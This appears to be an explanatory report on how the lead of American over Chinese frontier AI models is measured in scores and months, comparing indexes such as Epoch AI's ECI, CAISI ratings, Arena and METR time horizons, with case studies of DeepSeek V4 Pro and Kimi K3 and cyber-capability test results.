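# Evidence on Whether Leads in Frontier AI Widen or Erode

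## What does it mean for a lead in AI to widen or erode?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. The research group Epoch AI uses results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring models, to estimate each model's position on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By that measure, American companies built every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025. The best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Whether the gap is now growing, holding or shrinking matters to governments as well as to the companies.

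Public assessments of America's AI lead over China conflicted in 2026. On May 1 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the strongest Chinese model it had tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the American frontier. On July 16 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and a day later Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared the lead gone. Within another week CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the new model was well below the best American models at hacking. The dispute is partly about which tests to trust and partly about what "ahead" means. A few definitions clear up most of the disagreement over meaning.

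### The developers

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta, xAI, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. The American frontier labs mostly keep their models closed, so customers can access them only through the developer.

China has dozens of developers with much more varied origins. According to Gul, DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot makes Kimi, and the technology group Alibaba makes Qwen. The food-delivery company Meituan entered in June 2026 with a model that it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Many of these companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3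 on July 27, Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) presented this as a challenge to an American approach that lets a few companies and nations monopolize the technology.

"The American lead" therefore means the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one, whichever companies make them. Those companies change often. In Epoch AI's records, the top place went from Google in November 2025 to OpenAI in December and to Anthropic in June 2026. Among Chinese models, Moonshot had the highest score in April 2026, Alibaba in May, and Moonshot again in July. That month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 outscored every Google model on the index but trailed the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. So a company can lose its lead in weeks while its country stays ahead, and an American company can fall behind a Chinese one without the United States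 losing its lead.

### From chips to release

To build a frontier model, a developer needs data centers full of specialized chips and a very large body of text, code and images. Researchers design the model and the training procedure. The chips then run that procedure for weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026.

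Post-training follows this main run, and in it developers refine the model for particular kinds of work. They increasingly find their improvements there, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article about the same report. Better algorithms also raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Moonshot, in a statement quoted by Xinhua, credits Kimi K3 partly to a 250 percent gain in computing efficiency.

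Then staff test the model, and the company decides whether and how to release it. Chips matter again at this stage, because every answer to a user takes computing power. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of announcing Kimi K3 because it lacked computing power.

A follower can gain or lose ground at each of these steps. Export controls or a bigger budget change who has the chips. A follower may discover a better algorithm or read about one. It may train its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), build on an open-weight model that someone else paid to train, or steal a closed one. The leader's researchers may work faster than their rivals because they have the best AI to help them.

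Outsiders usually measure leads from release dates, which leave out the time a developer has a model before launching it. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview, or some version of it, from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch. If American companies hold finished models back longer than Chinese ones do, release dates understate the American lead.

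### Three ways to state a lead

The score gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's scores on a test or index at one date. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI when it appeared, about five points behind the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The meaning of a point depends on the scale. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a given task, so if the weaker model succeeds half the time, the stronger one succeeds three-quarters of the time.

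The time lag, which is what "months behind" normally means, is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, so its lag depends on when an American model first reached that score. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex fell just short of it on February 5, 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro passed it on March 5, which puts the lag between 4.4 and 5.3 months. scaling01 got the same range using a preliminary score, and a lag of less than two months when applying the same method to a different index.

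The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability. It is a forecast that depends on assumptions about chips, staff and other factors. scaling01 extended the past progress of Moonshot and Z.ai in a straight line and projected that both companies would reach Mythos Preview's level in late December 2026, about 8.6 and 8.8 months after its launch. The uncertainty ranges ran from roughly seven months to more than twelve.

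A forward-looking lag can be much longer than a time lag because the time lag is the score gap divided by the leader's pace, while the forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the follower's pace. If the gap is 3.5 points, the leader gains 7 points a year and the follower gains 5, the follower is six months behind (3.5 ÷ 7 of a year) but needs 8.4 months to reach the leader's current score (3.5 ÷ 5 of a year). The two lags are equal if both move at the same steady pace. If the follower is slower, the forward-looking lag is longer, and the time lag will grow for as long as the difference in pace lasts.

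### How the unit changes the answer

Suppose the leader gains 7 points a year on some index and the follower reaches each level six months later. The gap is half a year's progress, or 3.5 points. If the leader speeds up to 14 points a year and the follower does the same six months later, the gap grows to 7 points. The lead has then doubled in points but is still six months, and both measurements are correct.

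Something close to this doubling did happen. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with the pace changing in April 2024. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced step-by-step reasoning, the frontier has gained 14 points a year, while models without such reasoning have gained 6. If China's time lag had stayed constant over this period, the score gap would have grown much larger.

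Conversely, if both sides slowed from 14 points to 7, the score gap would halve and the follower would seem to be catching up, even though it was still as far behind in time. Tests with a maximum score mislead in a similar way, because the leader runs out of points to gain while the follower still has some. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, put the performance shortfall of Chinese models at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, a headline figure in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) was around 3 percent. Such figures call for care because they are score gaps, which may well reflect real catching up but don't show how many months behind the Chinese models are.

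A gap in points also doesn't convert to months at a fixed rate. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The mismatch is probably partly because scores rise in jumps. A strong release by the leader adds several points to the gap overnight, but it doesn't change how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level.

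Some measures of capability grow exponentially. One is the time horizon, the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in hours of skilled human work. scaling01 puts its doubling time at about four months. At that rate, when a leader's models handle 24-hour tasks, a follower six months behind handles tasks of about eight and a half hours. A year later, the figures are 192 hours and 68. The time lag and the ratio are unchanged, but the difference has grown from about 15 hours to 124.

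Which unit to use for a lead depends on the decision being made. A government preparing for a rival to acquire a particular hacking ability needs to know the lead in months, while a company choosing between two models this week needs to know the gap in their scores on tasks like its own.

### Four patterns

Measured as a time lag, a lead can develop in four ways. It is eroding if the lag gets shorter and steady if the lag stays about the same while both sides advance. It is widening if the lag gets longer, for whatever reason. A compounding lead grows faster the larger it is, because being ahead itself speeds up progress. The figures below are invented, and all four cases start from a lag of eight months.

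| Pattern | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eroding (two months a year) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Steady | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Widening (two months a year) | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Compounding (25% a year) | 8 | 10 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart because they differ by only a month and a half after three years, and the measured Chinese lag has changed by far more than that between releases. A single release can mislead about any of the patterns. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, after new American models came out. Several releases are needed to see whether a lag is growing or shrinking, and even a clear upward trend would not show that the lead was compounding without evidence about the cause.

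A lead can widen for reasons unrelated to being ahead, such as the leader getting more chips or the follower losing access to them. Chris McGuire, one of three fellows contributing to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), argues that closing the loopholes in American controls on chips, models and chipmaking tools would stretch the lead from months to years. Policy would cause that widening, and it could stop when the policy did. McGuire also suggests that the gap may already be growing because American companies use AI to develop their next models faster. If better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces still better AI, then being ahead widens the lead without further government action.

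Being ahead could also speed up the leader's progress without widening its lead. Suppose a leader's better models save it two months of work a year, while copying and open-weight releases save the follower three. The follower's lag then shrinks by a month a year.

### Why states care which pattern holds

If a lead builds on itself, a few months' advantage today becomes a much larger one later, and a rival finds it harder to catch up the longer it waits. Both sides then have reason to compete hard early, and the leader has reason not to pause for extra safety testing. If leads decay, whoever reaches a capability first has it alone for some months before rivals reach it too, so a developer gains less by hurrying and loses less by slowing down. This affects a choice that Axios says the US government faces after Kimi K3, since tougher safety rules could hold American companies back just as Chinese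 ones accelerate. How much those companies would lose depends on whether a month's delay grows, shrinks or stays the same over time. scaling01 considers the stakes high, expecting that within two or three years AI could do work that takes people months or years, and that whoever controls such systems would have a gigantic strategic advantage.

Michael Horowitz, another fellow writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, warns the United States not to assume that its advantage will sustain itself. He thinks the race to adopt AI across the economy and the armed forces matters more than the race to build the best model. A cheap, open, second-best model can be very valuable in the race for adoption. This argument is strongest if the lead stays at a few months, since the follower's model is then nearly as good as the leader's. A compounding lead would weaken the argument, because the second-best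 model would fall further behind every year.

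## How is a lead measured, and how much depends on the benchmark?

A lead, whether in points or months, is calculated from scores on particular tests. Evaluators combine each model's scores into one number. To measure the lead in months, they then estimate when the leader's models first reached the follower's number. Depending on how evaluators do this, DeepSeek V4 Pro was either two or eight months behind the American frontier when it came out in April 2026. Kimi K3, in July, was anywhere from level to more than seven months behind.

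### Ratings from right and wrong answers

A plain average of test scores counts an easy test as much as a hard one, and it can't compare models that took different tests. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with both problems. It looks at which students got which questions right, and from that pattern it estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students. It uses the simplest version of the method, in which a model of capability θ (theta) solves a task of difficulty δ (delta) with probability

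p = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ (sigma) is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. One extra unit of capability raises that to 73%, and two raise it to 88%. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. The formula has no natural zero, because adding ten to every θ and every δ changes none of the probabilities. The units are also arbitrary. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a scale on which a 400-point gain in capability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

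Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses a model's score on a whole benchmark instead of its results on single tasks, and this requires one more number. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = σ(α[C − D])

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α (alpha) its slope. The slope captures how quickly scores rise as models improve. If all the questions on a benchmark are about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them over a short stretch of progress. If the questions range from easy to very hard, scores climb slowly.

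Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model at 140 on the index should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the same two models should score 39% and 59%. The same 10-point difference in capability should therefore produce a 47-point gap on ARC-AGI and a 20-point gap on WeirdML.

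The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which placed models and benchmarks on one scale to forecast progress and detect sudden accelerations. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI value is meaningful only when compared with others, and a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

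### Ratings from votes

On Arena, a public website, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response. The site uses these votes, not an answer key, to give each model a rating like a chess player's. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains this kind of rating as a lottery. Each model holds a number of tickets equal to its strength, γ (gamma), and a single draw decides the winner, so model i beats model j with probability γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). The rating is the logarithm of that strength. On the usual scale, a model rated 400 points higher than another holds ten times as many tickets.

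A model with a 39-point lead gets 10^(39/400), or about 1.25, times as many votes as its rival, so it wins about 56% of their comparisons.

A lead expressed as a percentage of the ratings depends on where the scale starts. If both ratings are near 1,450, a 39-point lead is 2.7%. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any predicted vote, and the lead would drop to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.7%. The 56% predicted win rate would stay the same in both cases, so it is the better measure.

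Votes also record which response people like, usually after a quick look, rather than which one is correct. A model can be better at pleasing visitors than at solving hard problems.

### Ratings in hours of human work

The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models work on their own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its test suite has more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled contractors, with about five years of experience on average, attempt most of the tasks first, and their times set the task lengths. The model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

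GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model worked. Its chance of success varied among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Hours are easier to interpret than index points, and they have no built-in maximum. But METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks, and it tests only some models. Its log of updates through May 2026 includes no Chinese model after Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025. The time horizon is therefore of little direct use for measuring the current Chinese lag, but it does help in interpreting the ECI. Epoch AI found that, when the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon.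 If that still held in July 2026, Kimi K3, which scored five points below Claude Fable 5, could handle tasks about half as long.

### From points to months

Two models rarely have the same score, so an evaluator has to decide which of the leader's models counts as the follower's equal. scaling01 describes three ways to measure the lag. Using the nearest frontier model scoring above the follower gives the shortest lag, because the leader had certainly passed the follower's level by the time that model appeared, while using the nearest one scoring below gives the longest. An evaluator can also draw a smooth trend line through each side's best models and measure the time between the lines.

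Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months comes from comparing it with the nearest models above and below it. On Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier, Kimi K3's score of 157.3 corresponds to about February 10, 2026, 5.1 months before its release. scaling01's two trend lines were 6.1 months apart. The 6.1-month figure describes the usual gap between the countries more than Kimi K3's own lag, and it depends on the type of curve. Trend lines are also slow to reflect a real break in either direction.

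The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7, a lag of about seven months on the same trend line, to 159.7, a lag of about three months.

The choice of rule also explains most of the mismatch in Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models. The comparison put the gap at 8 points and four months, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months.

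Epoch AI measured the lag for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, by taking the best open-weight model and finding the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled scores. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that was probably a couple of points worse could pass. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

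The lenient rule thus accounts for two of the three missing months. The third is probably due to the frontier's uneven pace. In Epoch AI's later data, the best score rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 158.5 in early March 2026. That gain of 8 points in five months is faster than the longer-term average of 14 points a year.

The 5% rule is easier for a model to pass when its score is less certain, so poor data makes a follower look closer. The six-month figure is a better measure of the size of a lag, as opposed to whether a difference is statistically secure.

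### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

DeepSeek's technical report for V4 Pro put the model three to six months behind the frontier. By CAISI's reading, that report's benchmarks showed V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI ran nine benchmarks of its own choice and found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
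|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public) | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (public) | Contest mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fixing software faults | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (public) | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
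| CAISI rating | All subjects | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 Pro should solve it about 7% of the time.

CAISI's own results support both answers, two months and eight months. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems, and came within a point on GPQA. On those five tests alone, DeepSeek appears to have caught up with a model from February. But V4 Pro was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on hacking, abstract puzzles and PortBench.

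DeepSeek's numbers were accurate. CAISI repeated the company's GPQA test to check its own set-up and got the same result. The dispute is over which tests represent general capability. The ECI is a useful second measure because Epoch AI is independent of both governments and relies heavily on public benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, V4 Pro scored 149.2, just below GPT-5. That puts it 8.5 months behind when compared with the nearest frontier model above it, and 10.4 months behind when compared with the nearest one below. A lag of eight months therefore looks about right for overall capability, and if anything a little short.

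### Kimi K3: level or seven months behind

Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. None tested hacking or very long documents, and none was a serious test of mathematics.

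Outside evaluators also disagreed widely.

| Measure | Kimi K3's result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | First, ahead of Claude Fable 5 | None |
| Artificial Analysis index | Third | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| ECI | 155.5 at first, later 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |
| ExploitBench | 32%, against 76% for the best American models | Not converted to months |

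Arena's front-end coding test measures how well models build attractive web pages. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for customers, combines several benchmarks into an index from 0 to 100, and scaling01's central estimate of the lag on that index is about 1.5 months. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, the model that beat Kimi K3 had been out for seven months.

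The largest gap appeared in the cyber tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran together. ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and the model tries to turn each one into an attack. At the highest level of success, the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that level, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

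The size of the American lead on ExploitBench's 41 tasks depends on the scoring. Counted by complete attacks, the lead is 20 to zero. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, and on that score the leading American models averaged 76.2% against 32.2% for Kimi K3, a ratio of a little over two to one, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The count of complete attacks is more useful to a defender worried about working attacks, while the partial score is more informative about how soon Kimi's successors might manage them.

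In the second test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so six and seven times.

These results are preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench. The simulated network had no active defenders. The institutes also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the comparison measures what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

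AISI had seen a similar pattern in an earlier Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that on 70 narrow cyber tasks GLM-5.2 performed most like an American model released 4.3 months earlier. On the long network attack, where it had to combine its skills over many steps, it got only as far as one released almost seven months earlier.

### Tests that are too easy, too public or unevenly weighted

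A benchmark can distinguish only between models whose ability is close to its difficulty. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, questions of similar difficulty detect small differences within a narrow range of ability, while a wide mix of difficulties covers more models but with more noise. Data in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* illustrate how quickly models outgrow a benchmark. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on a contest-level test. GPT-5 scored 91% on the same contest-level test and 27% on FrontierMath.

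Saturated benchmarks, on which most strong models score near the maximum, hid part of the American lead. In CAISI's July report, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA and the American model Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. On one mathematics test, GLM-5.2 was ahead, 97.8% to 95.0%. But on PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80.1% and GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%.

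Developers may also train their models toward well-known tests. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. V4 Pro's results in software engineering fit this explanation. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on the private PortBench.

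But privacy can't fully explain the gap. V4 Pro's largest deficit, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive, which is public, although CAISI estimated that score from a sample of the tasks. ExploitBench is also public. Both have long, difficult tasks, as PortBench does, so it's hard to say how much of the gap on private tests comes from training toward public tests and how much from harder tasks.

Weighting also has a large effect on the measured lead. Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its index by hand. scaling01 objects that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index, and considers it a measure of everyday usefulness. In the ECI, the statistical fit determines how much each benchmark contributes. CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight, so a subject with one test can count as much as a subject with three. V4 Pro took nine tests, with only one each in abstract reasoning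 and hacking, and did badly on both of those.

The scores suggest that the lags differ because the two indexes rate older OpenAI models differently, rather than because the Artificial Analysis index overrates Kimi K3. Both indexes place Kimi K3 at roughly the same level. The 1.2-to-1.6-month range from Artificial Analysis matches the ages of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so that index places Kimi K3 between the two. Epoch AI's index (ECI) puts it almost level with Opus 4.8, at 157.3 against 157.7, but OpenAI had already passed that level on the ECI by March, with GPT-5.4 Pro.

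### Scales with a ceiling

The gap between two models' benchmark scores can shrink simply because scores can't exceed 100%. Suppose the leader stays exactly 8 ECI points ahead, and both models take a benchmark with the same slope as ARC-AGI. If the benchmark's difficulty is midway between the two models, they score 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 percentage points. After both gain another 16 ECI points, which takes about 14 months at the usual pace, they score 99% and 93%. The gap is now 6 percentage points, though the follower is still 8 ECI points behind.

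Fogelson and colleagues prove a general version of this. They start from an earlier paper by Gundlach and colleagues about "meek" models, whose developers spend the same amount on training every year while frontier developers' spending grows exponentially. Better chips and algorithms increase effective compute (training compute adjusted for these improvements) for both, but it grows faster at the frontier. The earlier paper found that meek models still end up almost level with frontier models on some common measures.

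The newer paper writes P(C) for a model's performance at effective compute C. If both developers start at C₀ and their compute grows by factors of b and a a year, with b larger than a and both above 1, the gap after t years is

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

A measure is "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero over time, whatever the values of a, b and C₀. Any measure that never falls as compute grows and has an upper limit is meek, because both terms approach the same limit. A measure without an upper limit is usually meek only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

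The same progress can look like convergence on one scale and divergence on another. Suppose a task takes many steps, each of which must succeed. If the leader makes an error on 0.5% of steps and the follower on 1%, their success rates per step differ by half a percentage point. The leader has an even chance of completing 138 steps in a row, and the follower 69. If both then cut their error rates tenfold, the gap in success rates shrinks to 0.05 points, but the leader now has an even chance of completing about 1,390 steps and the follower about 690, so the gap in steps grows roughly tenfold.

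The theorem concerns the long run and gives no timeline. Fogelson and colleagues note that gaps on bounded scales first widen and then narrow, possibly over a long period. Their result covers both a follower with a fixed budget and one whose compute grows more slowly than the leader's, so it applies to a Chinese developer under export controls.

A ceiling effect probably accounts for some of the reported narrowing in Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage figures, which drew on the LiveBench ranking. But the shortfall fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and GLM-5.2 came out that month, so a good new model probably caused much of the drop. scaling01 checked for a ceiling effect more directly on the Artificial Analysis index, using a transformation that stretches out scores near the limits. Moonshot and Z.ai still had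 faster peak rates of progress than the American companies, so a ceiling effect doesn't account for the catching up on that index.

### How long a model may think

A model's score also depends on how much computing power the evaluator lets it use. CAISI gave every model the same allowance of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The allowance was a weighted total of one million for PortBench and CTF-Archive, and half that for SWE-Bench Verified. Equal token limits don't make spending equal. V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model with a similar rating, on five of seven benchmarks. An evaluator with the same budget for each model could allow the cheaper one more attempts. However, scaling01 argues that Kimi K3 needs more reasoning than American models for comparable results, a weakness that most benchmarks don't penalize.

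The measured lag also depends on whether OpenAI's Pro versions count as part of the frontier. They use extra computing power on each answer and set several of the ECI records. Without them, the first American model above Kimi K3 in Epoch AI's data would be the standard GPT-5.5, from April 23. Kimi K3's minimum lag would then drop from 4.4 months to 2.8, much closer to the result on the Artificial Analysis index. The Pro versions belong in a measure of the best that a country's developers can do, but not in a comparison of what most customers use.

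Even the wording of a prompt can change a model's score. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

### Models that nobody outside can test

An index can include only models that someone has tested, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. Epoch AI lists this as a reason its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too small.

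How much an unreleased model changes a measured lead depends on how the lead is measured. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched to a limited group on April 7, 2026, would score about 161 on the ECI. Adding it to the chart didn't change Kimi K3's time lag, which depends on when American models first reached Kimi K3's lower level. A strong unreleased model does widen the score gap and lengthen the forward-looking lag, the time a trailing lab will need to reach the leading model's level. scaling01 projected that Moonshot would take 8.6 months to reach Mythos Preview's level, which becomes about ten months if counted from when Anthropic began using the model internally.

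The time lag depends on how much longer American companies hold back finished models than Chinese companies do. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month. That is a guess, because few developers disclose when they finish a model.

Leaving Mythos Preview out of CAISI's July report would have made little difference to the American lead on PortBench, a programming test, but a large difference on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by only 2 points on PortBench (80 to 78), but by 16 on ExploitBench (57 to 41).

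### Can CAISI judge a Chinese model fairly?

Critics of CAISI's eight-month figure have two good arguments. The agency belongs to the US government, which has an interest in showing that American companies are ahead. It also designed PortBench and keeps the tasks private, which makes the benchmark hard to train for but prevents DeepSeek and other outsiders from checking the tasks for mistakes or for features that favor American models.

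CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't pick them by their results. This rules out the simplest kind of cherry-picking, but the set may still have suited American models from the start, and it has since changed. The overall rating in CAISI's July 2026 report includes ExploitBench and leaves out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done poorly in May. CAISI's May and July estimates of the lag are therefore not strictly comparable.

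Bias at CAISI would still explain little of V4 Pro's measured lag. CAISI published results in which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6, and it reported the model's cost advantage. The ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, wrote ARC-AGI-2. Without PortBench, V4 Pro would still have large deficits on ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive, and its lag on the ECI is at least as long as the one CAISI reports. The critics have a stronger case against relying on CAISI alone for a claim about one narrow skill, where there may be no other evaluation to compare.

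### Does the choice of test change the direction?

Fogelson and colleagues warn that one measure could show the gap between the United States and China growing while a similar one showed it shrinking. In scaling01's July 2026 projections, for example, the Chinese trend line overtakes the American one in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never crosses it on the ECI, which means the American line on the ECI rises at least as steeply as the Chinese one.

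Neither projection is strong evidence about 2027. Both extend recent trends, and on an index that stops at 100 the two curves flatten near the top, so a very small difference could determine whether they cross there. The ECI avoids that problem, but its trend for each country depends on a handful of record-setting models.

Even within the ECI, whether a lead widens or narrows depends on which companies are compared. scaling01 estimated that Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI, 13.8 for Moonshot and 25 for Anthropic (18.1 without Mythos Preview). At those rates, Z.ai was catching up with OpenAI but falling further behind Anthropic.

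## How has the gap between American and Chinese models moved since 2023?

Chinese developers took 14 months to beat GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By early 2025 they were only a few months behind the frontier. Since then the lag has risen and fallen with each major release, and measures differ on whether it is growing or shrinking, partly because evaluators use different tests and replace them as models improve. Comparing one index's figure from 2024 with another's from 2026 doesn't show a trend, so it's safer to follow each measure separately.

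### The ECI

Epoch AI calculated the Chinese lag for each day through the end of 2025. It took the best Chinese score on the ECI so far and found the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Under this rule, the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model.

The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. Epoch AI puts the shortest lag at four months but doesn't name the models. One of the closest approaches was in July 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 146.8 for OpenAI's o3, released 3.3 months earlier. That lag is shorter than the stated minimum, probably because the scores have changed. *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that new results can slightly change older models' scores.

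Chinese scores then stalled. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, released between September and December 2025, all scored between 144.6 and 145.3. No Chinese model had passed o3 by the end of the year, so the lag had grown to eight and a half months. The best Chinese model also fell further behind in score, from about two points below xAI's Grok 4 in July to almost nine below Google's Gemini 3 Pro in December.

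The lead seemed to widen fast over those five months, but in July 2026 Kimi K3 brought the lag back to 4.4 months, counting from the first American model to score higher. By the same method, the lag was 3.3 months for the Qwen model a year earlier. The difference of about a month is well within the uncertainty of Kimi K3's score, which allows a lag of three to seven months. So the lag just after a strong Chinese release was about the same in both summers.

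Popular accounts describe a larger change. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts in 2022 put the American lead at three years or more, and that by July 2026 it had seemingly shrunk to weeks. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. The lag on the ECI since 2023 has stayed between these extremes. Part of the apparent drop comes from early estimates that were too high.

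### CAISI's evaluations

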